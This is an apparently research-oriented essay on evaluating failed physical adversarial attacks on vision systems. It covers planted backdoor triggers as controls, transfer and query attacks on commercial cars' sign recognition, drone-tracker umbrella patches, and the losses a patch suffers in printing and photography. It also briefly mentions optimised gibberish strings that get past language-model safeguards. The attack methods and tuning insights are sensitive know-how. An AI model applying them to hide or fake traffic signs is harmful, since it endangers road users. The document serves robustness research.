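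Later work confirmed the conjecture. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, cite 2023 work by Zou and colleagues that used optimisation to find strings of apparent gibberish that get past a model's safeguards when added to a harmful request. The attacks that AI agents designed in *Claudini* are a later example.

Text attacks remained inefficient for some time, though. Rando and colleagues describe automated search over text as close to random search, and say that the best attacks often come from people. No one appears to have published a rerun of the 2023 test cases with newer attacks. *TROPT* (2026), a software framework that can run dozens of text-search methods, would make a rerun easier, but it describes its comparison of methods as only a first step towards standard benchmarks.

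### Planting a physical weakness

The equivalent for a physical attack is to train a weakness into a copy of the target model, so that a particular printed pattern causes an error. Security researchers call such a weakness a backdoor or trojan, and the pattern that activates it a trigger. The evaluators confirm that the trigger works through the real camera, then give the model to the attack team without saying it contains anything unusual. Unlike a positive control, this test requires the team to find the working patch.

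No published study appears to have done all of this with a printer and a camera, so the physical test described here is a proposal. Several studies have tried parts of it digitally.

The closest example is *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* by Raj, Pal and Arora (2025). They trained 50 face recognition networks, each with a different accessory as its trigger, such as green sunglasses or a red hat. Their search first optimised an unrestricted pattern, then looked for real accessories that resembled it. Its top five candidates included the type and colour of the true trigger for 74% of the networks, compared with 56% for a brute-force search that pasted accessories onto faces.

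The search did better when any accessory that fooled the network counted as a success. For 92% of the networks, it found an accessory, not necessarily the planted one, that worked more than 80% of the time. When a network responded only to two accessories worn together, the search identified the trigger in 20% of cases but found a combination that worked in 80%. A physical test should therefore count any printed object that works, whether or not it resembles the trigger.

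In *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), entrants had to discover four secret triggers in an image classifier by any method. One entry identified all four, and another identified three. But the entrants knew the triggers existed, and people who know a solution exists may search longer than they otherwise would. Evaluators can avoid this by mixing models that contain planted triggers with unmodified ones.

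### Confirming the trigger through the camera

A trigger that works in digital images may fail in print. In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) trained four detectors to miss traffic signs that carried a blue square. The table shows what share of signs with the square each detector missed.

| Detector | Square added digitally | Real square, photographed |
|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 93.8% | 59.6% |
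| Faster R-CNN | 94.9% | 62.0% |
| DINO | 97.8% | 85.2% |
| YOLOv5 | 93.0% | 65.6% |

The two columns use different sets of signs, so the camera may not account for the whole drop. With an older method of planting the weakness, FCOS missed 62% of the digital signs but only 15% of the photographed ones. If an evaluator had set τ at 50% and checked that trigger only digitally, the attack team would have received a problem that might have no solution, and the evaluator could have learned nothing from the team's failure.

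Changes in viewing angle cause similar problems. *Detector Collapse* (2024) found that fixed-pattern triggers became much less reliable as the angle and distance changed, and used a real basketball as the trigger instead. In phone-camera tests for *BadCLIP++* (2026), some sticker triggers lost most of their effect when tilted or off-centre. Evaluators should therefore plant the weakness using varied simulated views, then photograph the printed trigger under the same conditions as in the test that produced the original null result.

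Sometimes evaluators train a model to respond to a trigger and still find none that works through a camera. If a detector cannot learn to respond to any printed pattern that fills 10 or 15 pixels, as the patches in the Mojave Desert test probably did, an attacker is unlikely to find one that size that works.

### A worked example

Suppose a team has failed to find a sticker that hides a stop sign from a detector. The attacker may use one sticker up to 20 centimetres square, and τ is 50%. Evaluators make 20 copies of the detector and train a different trigger into each, all within the attacker's limits. They also train each copy to ignore many similar patterns, so that it doesn't respond to anything vaguely like the trigger. The inner images in the binarization test serve the same purpose.

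The evaluators print each trigger and photograph it on a sign from 30 independent poses. One trigger hides the sign in 24 of the 30 photographs, giving a 95% interval of about 63% to 90%. A scrambled version of the same sticker hides it in one. The original trigger qualifies because its whole interval lies above 50%. The evaluators replace any trigger that doesn't qualify.

The attack team receives the 20 planted detectors and five unmodified ones in random order. It runs the same search with the same computing budget as before, and submits one sticker design for each detector. The evaluators print the designs and photograph them from 30 poses. A sticker counts as working if the detector fails to detect the sign in at least half of the photographs.

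The share of planted detectors on which the sticker works is an estimate of p, the chance that the whole experiment would find a weakness if one exists. The table shows what three possible results would imply about the original null result, assuming a barrier and a weakness were equally likely at the outset.

| Stickers that worked | 95% interval for p | Probability of a barrier |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 20 | 3% to 30% | 51% to 59% |
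| 14 of 20 | 48% to 85% | 66% to 87% |
| 19 of 20 | 76% to 99% | 81% to 99% |

If the attack succeeds on only two of the 20 planted detectors, the original null result should barely change anyone's mind. Even if it succeeds on 14, the range of plausible success rates is wide, because 20 detectors are a small sample.

The evaluators should also score as many random stickers in simulation as the attack tried, then print the best one for each planted detector. The team's 14 successes are much stronger evidence for its method if this random search works on only one of the 20 detectors than if it works on 12. The evaluators should test the unmodified detectors too, since a sticker that works on one of them and keeps working in new photographs directly refutes the claimed barrier.

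Photographing the triggers, their scrambled versions, the team's stickers and the random ones would take 2,550 pictures. The evaluators could train fewer models by putting several triggers in each. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 in a single image classifier, which lowered its accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. But a property of that one model could help or hinder the search for all 12, so they would provide less evidence than triggers in 12 separate models.

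### Planted and natural weaknesses

The biggest doubt about these tests is whether a planted weakness is as hard to find as a natural one. Casper and colleagues warn that it may be much easier to find, because planting tends to create an unusually strong link between the trigger and the error.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence for this, from a US intelligence research programme on planted weaknesses. Researchers optimised digital patches against traffic-sign models, some of which had planted triggers. On the models with triggers, some small patches worked more than 80% of the time. Where the sign under attack had a trigger, 73% of these patches caused the same wrong label as the trigger, so the researchers had rediscovered the planted behaviour without looking for it. Apart from such rediscoveries,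 no small patch on a sign reached 80%, whereas the planted triggers worked almost every time.

The 73% is a share of the strong patches, not of the triggers, so it doesn't show how many planted weaknesses the search missed. Natural weaknesses are not always weaker than planted ones. Raj and colleagues ran their search on ten face recognition networks with nothing planted in them, and in half it found an accessory that fooled the network more than 80% of the time.

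If natural weaknesses are harder to find than planted ones, the estimate of p is too high. Suppose the team finds 70% of planted weaknesses but would find only 35% of natural ones. The null result then raises the probability of a barrier from 50% to 61%, not to the 77% that the 70% rate would imply. So the team must pass this test before its null result deserves confidence, but passing is not enough on its own.

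Evaluators can narrow the gap by planting weaker triggers. Casper and colleagues trained a classifier to respond to everyday objects such as forks and apples, and these triggers worked only 31% to 43% of the time. In a physical test, triggers still have to exceed τ through the camera, which limits how weak they can be. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) notes that making a trigger less visible often makes it more fragile under physical changes, so the triggers that meet this requirement will tend to be bold. Bold patterns are not necessarily easy for an optimiser to find, but a test that uses only bold patterns may not reveal that a search is poor at finding subtler ones.

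A planted weakness can also be harder to find than a natural one. For four of the thirteen defences that Zimmermann and colleagues studied, the improved attack broke the defence but still failed the binarization test. If an attack fails on both the test and the real model, its failure on the real model is still poor evidence of a barrier. It isn't evidence of a weakness either, since the test problem had a solution only because someone planted one.

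Training also changes the model. Dunnett and colleagues found that planting the blue-square trigger lowered FCOS's accuracy score on ordinary signs from 58.5 to 56.4, and DINO's from 59.3 to 53.2. The more the copy differs from the original, the less evaluators can infer from a search's success on the copy about its chances on the original. They should check that both models perform similarly on clean photographs and that their confidence scores cover a similar range. Making the copy also requires the model's parameters, which outsiders testing a commercial car do not have.

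## Limited access to the model and the system around it

Researchers who test a commercial car from the outside usually cannot access the parameters of its sign detector or send images directly to it. They design a pattern using a surrogate model, print it and drive the car past it. If the car still reads the sign correctly, the pattern may not have transferred to the car's detector. Or it may have fooled the detector while the surrounding software corrected the error. In both cases, a better pattern could still exist.

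### What a failed transfer attack measures

Let r_S(x) and r_T(x) be the error rates that an object x causes on the surrogate and the target. A transfer attack searches for the object x_S that maximises r_S, and the test measures r_T(x_S). A barrier claim is about the maximum of r_T over all feasible objects. Even a perfect search on the surrogate reveals little about that maximum if the two models err on different objects.

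Ma and colleagues compared two attacks that make detectors report a stop sign where there is none. The older one, SIB, optimises individual pixels, with YOLOv3 as the surrogate. Their own attack, DiffSign, uses an image generator to design posters, with YOLOv5 as the surrogate. They pasted the patterns into digital scenes at random sizes and angles and counted how often each detector reported a stop sign.

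| Detector | SIB | DiffSign |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 98.6% (surrogate) | 92.8% |
| YOLOv4 | 0.9% | 78.6% |
| YOLOv5 | 0.5% | 82.2% (surrogate) |
| YOLOv11 | 3.0% | 84.4% |
| Faster R-CNN | 20.4% | 99.9% |
| Mask R-CNN | 6.7% | 100% |
| DETR | 4.3% | 42.0% |
| SSD | 1.8% | 81.8% |

SIB failed on YOLOv4, but DiffSign succeeded in 78.6% of cases, also without access to the model. A researcher with only SIB might have concluded that YOLOv4 resists fake stop signs. DiffSign's success shows that SIB's failure was poor evidence about fake signs in general, though it doesn't prove that a better SIB pattern exists, because the two attacks produce different kinds of image.

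Strengthening an attack on its surrogate can make it transfer worse. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) attacked drones that follow a person by keeping the box around that person at a constant size. A pattern printed on an umbrella shrinks the box, so the drone flies closer to restore it. On a digital score averaged over lenient and strict thresholds, a version of the pattern optimised for the whole approach had higher white-box success than a basic version (53.6% against 33.9%) but lower transfer success (4.0% against 13.1%). Choosing a pattern for a transfer test by its white-box score would therefore have selected the one that transfers worse. The basic pattern may have worked better on other trackers because it looked a little like a standing person.

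A transfer test can also make a defence look stronger than it is. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested a defence by attaching two printed bars to a real 35-mile-per-hour sign. Undefended classifiers read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases and defended ones in 12 of 16. But the 16 cases come from only four photographs, one at each of four distances, each classified by four networks. The attack was optimised on fixed models rather than the defended networks, and the paper leaves attacks that use the defended networks' gradients to future work. The defence may have removed a weakness or only made the classifiers less like the models used to build the attack.

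### What query access adds

An attacker with query access can search for adversarial examples directly on the target model. If the attack fails, the cause cannot be a difference between a surrogate model and the target, but the search may still have been too weak.

The most restricted form of query access returns only the model's final label. This makes the search hard, because most small changes to a pattern leave the label unchanged. *GRAPHITE* (Feng, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2020) puts each candidate pattern through many simulated changes of view and measures the share for which the model gives the target label. This share changes gradually as the pattern improves, so an optimiser can use it. The method first finds a small area to alter and then improves the pattern inside it.

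The method found an attack for all 1,806 combinations of true sign and target label on a classifier of German traffic signs. It used about 126,000 queries for each combination, and the patterns worked in 77.8% of simulated views on average. One pattern, printed as stickers, fooled the classifier in 201 of 210 photographs. When Feng and colleagues no longer required patterns to survive changes of view, an average of 566 queries was enough for 92.2% of the combinations. A researcher limited to a few hundred queries may therefore find patterns that work digitally but fail in print because the query budget was too small.

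Later attacks on other models also needed thousands of queries. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* lists an earlier patch attack on detectors that used up to 110,000 queries and had no physical test. *IAP* (2025) succeeded on 89% to 97% of images across five classifiers with 12,000 queries. It used a surrogate model to estimate which parts of each image mattered most.

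Few outsiders could run that many queries on a car. If the only output is the sign shown on the dashboard, each query requires showing the camera a pattern and waiting for the display to respond. At one query a minute, 126,000 queries would take 87 days. The display can also hide changes in the detector's output, as explained earlier. A null result from a query attack should therefore be reported with the number of queries, the type of output the attacker saw, and an effort curve.

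### Thirty combinations on four cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues ran the first large-scale test of physical attacks on commercial sign recognition. They used three published attacks: RP2 (the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues), SIB, and the later FTE. They built each attack on two surrogate models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, which made six designs. They tested these on four car models, which they labelled C1 to C4 without revealing which was which.

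The study used a stop sign and a 25-mile-per-hour speed limit sign. Testing six designs on four cars with both signs would have made 48 combinations, but the study had 30, equivalent to testing all six designs on five pairings of car and sign. Commercial systems do not all recognise the same signs. For instance, one of the two cars that Ma and colleagues tested doesn't recognise stop signs, so trying to hide a stop sign from it would be meaningless.

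Wang and colleagues ran each combination three times. Two combinations succeeded every time and the other 28 never did, so the average success rate was 6.7%, compared with 51.6% in the original papers.

Three failures in a row are compatible with a success rate as high as 63%, so the result for any single combination is weak evidence. But the overall shortfall is too large to be bad luck. If every combination had a 51.6% chance of success in each run, three failures in a row would happen about 11% of the time, or in three or four combinations out of 30. The all-or-nothing pattern also suggests that the outcome depended far more on the pairing of attack and car than on chance, so testing new designs would have been more informative than repeating the same tests.

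Wang and colleagues checked their reproductions of the three attacks, so the failures are unlikely to be due to faulty copies. They also ruled out that the cars were getting the speed limits from stored maps, which no sticker could have affected. The two successes show that the printed signs and the scoring could register a working attack, at least on the car where they occurred.

In the road tests, the cars drove at no more than 5 miles per hour. This is sensible for safety, but a slow car has more time to detect a sign than one at normal speed. How much this matters depends on what the car does after detecting the sign once.

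### How memory changes the odds

C2, C3 and C4 have the sign memory described earlier, which Wang and colleagues call spatial memorization. C1 does not.

Suppose a car with this memory has k independent chances to detect the sign, and the attack succeeds on each with probability p. Hiding a sign takes success on all k chances, and making one appear takes only one, so

chance of hiding a sign = p^k,

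chance of making a sign appear = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.9 and k = 10, the chance of hiding a sign is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The chance of making one appear is 1 − 0.1¹⁰, or nearly 100%.

| Success per chance (p) | Hiding, 10 chances | Hiding, 50 chances | Appearing, 10 chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | almost 0% | almost 0% | 65% |
| 0.50 | 0.1% | almost 0% | 99.9% |
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.5% | almost 100% |
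| 0.99 | 90% | 61% | almost 100% |

In Wang and colleagues' version of the formula, the number of chances is inversely proportional to the car's speed. A car at 5 miles per hour therefore gets five times as many chances as one at 25. If the faster car has ten chances and p is 0.9, slowing down reduces the probability of hiding the sign from 35% to 0.5%. A hiding attack that fails at 5 miles per hour could still work fairly often at ordinary speeds. Slow driving has the opposite effect on an attack that makes a sign appear.

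The formulas assume that the chances are independent, but outcomes in consecutive frames are correlated. If they were perfectly correlated, so that the attack either worked throughout a drive or failed throughout, the probability of hiding the sign would be 90%, not 35%. The formulas also assume the same p at every distance. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability 0.99 on nine chances and 0.09 on the tenth, perhaps because the pattern stops working at close range. The average is still 0.9, but the probability of hiding the sign falls to 8%. Researchers therefore need frame-by-frame results for whole drives, because an average over frames can't show whether an attack would get past the memory.

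Memory can also produce a false null. If a car has already detected the sign without the patch and still has that detection in memory when the next run begins, a hiding attack will seem to fail even if the patch prevents new detections. Wang and colleagues recommend moving the car away from the site after every run and confirming that the memory has cleared.

### Whether memory explains the failures

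Memory alone does not explain the results on the four cars. C1 has no memory and resisted every attack, so its resistance must have another cause. Both successful attacks were on C2, which has memory. If memory were the main obstacle to hiding signs, C1 should have been the easiest car to fool. But C1 was the only car without memory, and it presumably also differed from the others in its camera, detector and training data.

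Wang and colleagues also recalculated how often white-box hiding attacks on research models would succeed if those models had a memory. The success rate fell to 6.6% for RP2 and 5.2% for FTE, but SIB still succeeded 45.1% of the time, so memory does not defeat every white-box attack.

Nobody had optimised RP2 or FTE for the stricter goal, so their low scores are not evidence of a barrier to achieving it. Optimising for average success over many views can leave a few views in which the attack fails, and one such view is enough for the car to remember the sign. Optimising for the worst views instead might lower average success somewhat but hide the sign on far more drives. The simulated stop-sign attacks described earlier improved in a similar way once researchers optimised them for the distances at which braking is decisive.

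The transfer results give a rough idea of the possible combined effect of memory and limited access. When Wang and colleagues tried the attacks on six open models, the average success rate was 39.1% by the older measure and 12.6% after they accounted for memory. At 12.6%, one would expect two or three successes on the three cars with memory, and there were two. The failures on those cars could therefore have occurred even if their detectors weren't unusually robust.

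C1 is harder to explain. It was tested against at least six designs, and if each had an independent 39.1% chance of success, all six would fail only about 5% of the time. The true probability is probably higher because the designs share surrogates and methods. C1's detector may be more robust than the open models, or it may be less like the two surrogates. Wang and colleagues did not determine the cause.

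If memory works as described, attacks that make signs appear should do well on commercial cars. Ma and colleagues tested DiffSign on two of these cars, driving each past the poster ten times in every scenario and clearing each car's memory between runs. The cars displayed the false sign in 97% of runs. This fits the prediction, but DiffSign also transfers much better than older attacks when no memory is involved, so the result doesn't show how much memory contributed.

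A sign stored in the car's memory doesn't always change how the car drives. In Ma and colleagues' driving simulations, DiffSign made the car stop in all ten runs and SIB in none. The simulated car detected the SIB poster only at short range, too late to affect its decision. The formula for false signs gives the probability that the car registers a sign at some point. If the formula is used to predict a stop, k should include only the opportunities that come early enough for the car to brake.

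### White-box tests with the manufacturer

The 28 failures combine the effects of the surrogates, the memory and whatever robustness the detectors have. The most direct way to separate these effects is to generate the attack patterns using the car's own model. A manufacturer could give researchers the model's parameters under a confidentiality agreement, or run their attack code itself and return the patterns.

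The researchers would then make two patches under the same physical limits, one optimised on a surrogate and one on the car's detector. They would drive the same car past both and record the detector's output in every frame and the sign shown on the dashboard. The table shows how to interpret the main results if the surrogate patch has already failed to hide the sign from the car.

| Surrogate patch fools the detector | White-box patch fools the detector | White-box patch fools the whole car | Interpretation |
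|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | The first attack failed for lack of access |
| No | Yes | No | The detector is vulnerable, but the surrounding software stopped this patch |
| Yes | Yes | No | The detector was vulnerable all along, and the surrounding software stopped both patches |
| No | No | No | Lack of access was not the only problem; the search may be weak or there may be a barrier |

Only the last row is evidence of a barrier in the detector, and only if the white-box search passes the checks described earlier. The agreement should also let the researchers publish whatever they find. If manufacturers could block publication of successful attacks, the published record would consist mostly of failed attacks.

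Xie and colleagues suggest that researchers could also get white-box access by buying the same product and reverse-engineering it, which doesn't require the manufacturer's cooperation. But if the researchers recover the model only approximately, they have another surrogate, although probably a close one.

### The same system around an open model

Researchers can also build the car's other software around a detector whose parameters are public. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) argues for testing on real hardware with the whole control loop running.

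Xie and colleagues built a complete tracking drone around open tracking models and attacked it with white-box access. For safety, a person carried the drone towards the umbrella used in the attack until the tracker's bounding box returned to its original size, which approximates where a flying drone would have stopped. They tested seven starting distances between 6 and 12 metres.

The pattern optimised for the whole approach brought the drone within half a metre in every run on both trackers Xie and colleagues tested it on. The basic pattern never did on any of four trackers. They also report 100% success at getting the drone within 9 metres, the range of a net gun, but some runs began closer than that, so the half-metre result is more informative.

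These results show that the control loop did not protect the drone from an attacker with full access. If the same pattern failed on a commercial drone with similar control software, a difference between the trackers would be a more likely cause than the control loop. Xie and colleagues did affect three commercial drones without access to their models, and some demonstrations ended with the drone captured or crashed. The low digital transfer scores therefore underestimated the threat to real products.

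For traffic signs, researchers could run an open detector in a car with the memory switched on and then off, using the same patches and the same drives. This would isolate the effect of memory, which comparing C1 with three different cars cannot do. They would have to guess some details of the commercial software, such as how many frames must show a sign before the car remembers it, so they should try several versions.

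### Surrogates of graded similarity

If nobody outside the company can get the target model's parameters, attacks built on several surrogates can still help show whether limited access explains a failure, as long as some surrogates are much more similar to the target than others. If success rises steadily with similarity, the failures with the least similar surrogates probably reflect limited access. That explanation is less likely if patches built on very similar surrogates also fail.

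*Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) recommends using more than two surrogates, with at least one very similar to the target and at least one very different. It measures similarity by centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two networks represent the same inputs internally. Calculating CKA requires access to the target's internals, so the manufacturer could do it and publish only the scores.

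*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) reviews a theoretical result in which transfer depends both on how well the attack works on its surrogates and on the largest discrepancy between models. If a patch barely works on its own surrogate, we can't infer anything about how similar the models are from its failure on another model. Researchers should therefore report each patch's success on its surrogate alongside its success on the target.

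Recent results cover much of the range of similarity between models. At the similar end, *Beyond Crash* tested patches built on one driving model on two versions of a closely related model, which had the same type of image-processing backbone but different layers after it. The patches scored 100% on one measure of success and about as well as a white-box attack on the other. A car maker that updates only the later layers of a driving model should not expect old patches to stop working.

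Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, covered more varied models. They measured the similarity of two detectors, a and b, by the angle between their gradients:

similarity = (g_a · g_b) / (‖g_a‖ ‖g_b‖).

Here g_a and g_b are the gradients for the same image. A value near 1 means the same change to the pattern would help against both detectors, and a negative value means a change that helps against one tends to weaken the pattern against the other. Liu and colleagues selected four dissimilar detectors as surrogates and optimised one camouflage pattern against all of them. They tested it in simulation and on a 1:18 scale model car, counting a success when a detector's confidence in the car fell below 50%.

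| Detectors | Success in simulation | Success on the printed model |
|---|---|---|
| The four surrogates | 76.8% | 65.7% |
| Other convolutional networks | 82.1% | 72.8% |
| Other vision transformers | 80.0% | 70.6% |

The camouflage worked slightly better on the other detectors than on the surrogates, so a lack of direct access didn't reduce its success. But Liu and colleagues chose the surrogates using gradients from every detector in a pool, including the ones they later treated as unknown. An outsider attacking a commercial car could not choose surrogates this way. Attacks built on one surrogate, or on two with nearly the same design, did much worse on dissimilar detectors.

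Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) estimate the effect of access more directly in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*. They optimised digital patches against different pairs of detectors and measured each detector's mean average precision, an accuracy score that stronger attacks reduce more. SSD scored 52.1 with a plain white patch. A patch optimised against YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, but not SSD, reduced this to 32.1, and one optimised against YOLOv5 and SSD reduced it to 21.0. The attack without access to SSD therefore had nearly two thirds of the effect of the attack with access.

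The result for YOLOv5 was the opposite. A patch built on the other two detectors reduced its score to 28.2, while one built on YOLOv5 and SSD reduced it only to 33.1. Access to the target did not guarantee a better patch, because the optimiser had to balance two surrogates and some pairs worked better than others. Zhu and colleagues call their printed patches highly successful but support this only with pictures, so their numbers apply to digital attacks.

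Each design in Wang and colleagues' road tests was built on only one surrogate. Repeating the tests on the same cars and at the same speed, but with patches built on several dissimilar detectors, would show how many of the 28 failures came from relying on a single surrogate. C1 would be the most informative car to test first, because memory can't account for any failure there.

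## Where the attack is lost between pixels and camera

Even a team with full access to a model can find that its printed patch has no effect. The pattern may have stopped working at the printer or the camera, or it may never have worked on more than a few images. Researchers can locate the failure with a relaxation ladder, in which they start from the failed physical attack and remove one constraint at a time until the attack succeeds. The last constraint they removed is the first place to look for the cause.

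### The rungs

The table lists the rungs from easiest to hardest. Each keeps the constraints of the rungs above it in the table.

| Rung | What is added | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Free pixels, one image | Only the limits on size and position | Optimise a pattern in any colours for a single image |
| 2. One pattern, many images | Different objects, distances and positions | Optimise one pattern on many images and test it on new ones |
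| 3. Limited detail | Blur at the working distance | Remove any detail too fine for the camera |
| 4. Printable colours | The printer's range | Allow only colours measured from real prints |
| 5. Print and photograph | Real ink, paper, light and camera | Photograph the print from fixed positions |
| 6. Moving camera | Continuous changes of distance and angle | Film a whole approach |

As explained earlier, tightening the attacker's limits can never raise the best achievable success rate. Requiring one pattern to serve a fixed set of N images has the same effect. If rᵢ(δ) is the success rate of pattern δ on image i, then

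(1/N) Σᵢ max_δ rᵢ(δ) ≥ max_δ (1/N) Σᵢ rᵢ(δ).

The left side allows a different pattern for each image, while the right side requires one pattern for all images. The physical stages follow the same order only approximately, and only if researchers use the same objects, distances and angles throughout.

A true barrier on one rung is therefore also a barrier on every harder rung, and a working pattern rules out a barrier on its own rung and all easier ones. But researchers can't identify the cause of a drop in measured success between two rungs from the drop alone. They need to test both the old pattern, unchanged, and a new one, optimised with the extra constraint, on the harder rung. If the old pattern fails and the new one works, the drop occurred because the first search left out the constraint. If both fail, the constraint may be a barrier, provided the new search passes the checks described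 earlier.

### One pattern for every image

*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* covers the first four rungs in simulation. In the 24-image test described earlier, patches fitted to a single image always worked, while a shared free-colour patch worked on 14 images and a shared printable decal on 10. Using one pattern for every view therefore reduced the number of successes by 10 to 14, while making it printable reduced it by at most four.

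Both kinds of single-image patch had a perfect score, so the counts can't show how much printability weakened them. The decal team also measured how much of the vehicle the model missed outside the area the decal covered.

| Patch | Free colours | Printable |
|---|---|---|
| A separate patch for each image | 47.0% | 26.2% |
| One patch for all images | 6.5% | 3.0% |

Requiring a single shared pattern removed almost nine tenths of this effect, and requiring printable patches removed about half. Ink accounts for only part of the loss from printability, because the printable patches also had to be smooth, avoid fine detail and resemble an ordinary cargo marking. The comparison covers only one model and two pickup trucks seen from almost directly overhead. It is also not perfectly matched, since the shared printable decal had to fool a detector and withstand simulated printing as well.

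One shared free-colour patch removed just 3.3% of vehicle pixels outside its own area on the images used to optimise it, and 2.2% on new images, so overfitting alone does not explain why the shared patches were weak. A better shared pattern may still exist. The team compared patches fitted to one image with patches fitted to 855, and testing sizes in between would help explain the weakness. If success fell steadily from 1 image to 4, 16 and 64, and extra optimisation did not help, the images would probably need conflicting patterns. If extra optimisation restored success, the problem would be the search for a pattern.

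Many attackers don't need a universal decal. Someone who wants to hide one truck can optimise a decal for that truck, so a barrier to hiding every vehicle with the same pattern would not stop them.

Researchers should also vary patch size separately, because size can matter more than realism. With a decal 1.2 metres wide, removing every realism limit raised the success rate only from 0.1% to 4.2%. A printable decal 2.0 metres wide reached 12.7%, although the runs differed in other settings too. A plain grey square of the same width reached 8.2%, so much of the benefit of size may come from covering more of the vehicle.

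### How much detail the camera can resolve

A printed design consists of small squares of colour called texels. If the design is R texels and s metres wide, and each image pixel covers g metres of the scene, then

texels per image pixel = Rg/s.

The 2.0-metre decal is 256 texels wide, and each image pixel covers 0.056 metres of it. The decal is therefore about 36 pixels wide in the image, and each pixel spans 256 × 0.056 / 2.0 = 7.17 texels in each direction, blending about 51 texels (7.17 squared) into one colour. The decal team blurred the design to match during optimisation, so that the attack would not depend on detail the camera would lose.

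Lost detail could be a barrier to the attack because no search can recover it. Two designs that differ only in detail too fine for the camera produce the same image, so they have the same success rate. The design has 196,608 colour values, but its image has only about 3,800. That can still be enough for an attack, since the printable single-image patches stayed within the detail limit and worked every time.

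The limit was tighter in the Mojave Desert test, where a 160-pixel design shrank to 10 or 15 pixels in the video. Each video pixel spanned the width of 11 to 16 design pixels, which left roughly 300 to 700 colour values for the whole pattern. Researchers could check digitally whether any pattern that small would work by optimising unconstrained colours at 10 to 15 pixels on single drone frames. If a strong search still failed, sharper printing would not help.

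In the decal simulations, the attack's success fell steeply as altitude increased. The table covers views from nearly straight above, with the decal's width in pixels calculated from the camera's focal length.

| Altitude | Width of the decal in the image | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 19 to 30 m | 75 to 47 pixels | 69.1% |
| 30 to 40 m | 47 to 36 pixels | 18.2% |
| 40 to 50 m | 36 to 28 pixels | 6.7% |
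| 50 to 63 m | 28 to 23 pixels | 3.6% |

The team considers this trend consistent with the detail limit, but lost detail is unlikely to be the main reason. The team had already blurred the design for a view from about 40 metres, so the camera should have lost little further detail below that altitude. Success still fell from 69% to 18% within that range. The shared decal may suit close views better. Optimising a separate decal for each range of altitudes would test this.

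### The printer's colours

The decal team printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours to find out which ones its printer could reproduce. The printed colours were much duller than the requested ones. Average chroma, a measure of colour strength, fell from 60.1 to 32.7. The team then optimised decals with two palettes, one spread evenly over the digital colours and one taken from the scanned chart, keeping all other settings the same. The table gives average success rates over three runs for some of the models.

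| Model | Digital palette | Measured printer palette |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3 | 65.5% | 77.5% |
| SegFormer-B0 | 10.6% | 14.7% |
| CLIPSeg, asked to find "a car" | 55.3% | 43.4% |
| YOLOv8n | 6.2% | 4.4% |
| RetinaNet | 5.4% | 5.1% |

Across all 12 comparisons, the printer's colours clearly helped the attack in three, clearly hurt it in four and made no clear difference in five. Researchers therefore can't assume that a printer's limited colours will weaken an attack. This is consistent with the rule that constraints can't raise the best achievable success rate, because neither palette contains the other.

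The team ruled out two possible explanations. Stronger colours did not improve the attack on SegFormer-B0, although very dull ones weakened it. Varying the number of colours from 3 to 32 had no consistent effect. The choice of hues mattered most, as the three random palettes described earlier had suggested.

The team's software, not the printer, had reduced the chart to eight colours. A real attacker could use any colour the printer can produce, so failure with one palette is weak evidence that the printer's colour range prevents the attack. Researchers should try several palettes from the measured chart before drawing that conclusion.

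### Printing and photographing

In the toy-vehicle session, the attack probably lost most of its effect before printing, because even in simulation the decal did little better against RetinaNet than its unoptimised control.

In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) measured a loss at the printing stage. They optimised digital patches for five objects, including a cup and a potted plant, using standard settings against two detectors. They printed the patches on an industrial printer costing about $35,000 and photographed the objects from half a metre. The detectors' average confidence was 0.97 without a patch, 0.66 with the digital patches and 0.90 with the printed ones. Printing and photographing removed about three quarters of the patches' effect on confidence.

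The remaining effect was uneven across objects. Printed patches lowered YOLOv3's confidence in the cup from 0.97 to 0.58 but did not lower its average confidence in the other four objects. Most of the attacks would have failed even without being printed, since only two of the ten digital patches pushed confidence below 0.5, a common threshold for reporting an object.

When Biton and colleagues compared the digital patches with photographs of the printed stickers, 99.34% of the pixels differed. That figure means little by itself, because 78.26% of pixels also changed between photographs of an untouched scene taken 30 seconds apart. But the changes were larger for the stickers. On a scale of 0 to 255, the largest change in any pixel averaged 221 for the stickers and 75 for the repeated photographs. Printing and photographing the patches therefore altered their colours by more than camera noise,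 but this comparison does not separate the printer's effect from the camera's.

Wu, Lim and colleagues had earlier tried to isolate the sources of loss in *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019). Their patches hid people from detectors, but worked less well on posters than in digital images. The researchers made "paper dolls" by printing 20 photographs, laying separately printed patches over the people in them, and photographing the result. If the large posters had been the problem, the patches should have worked much better on the dolls. They worked only slightly better, so the researchers attributed most of the loss to the imaging process, such as the camera's processing, pixelation and compression. But the dolls were also printed, and the researchers discounted the effect of printing only because the printouts looked accurate.

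They also used an unusually well-matched control, the same poster held upside down. It had the same ink, colours and size as the attack but performed poorly, so the posters' remaining effect depended on the specific pattern.

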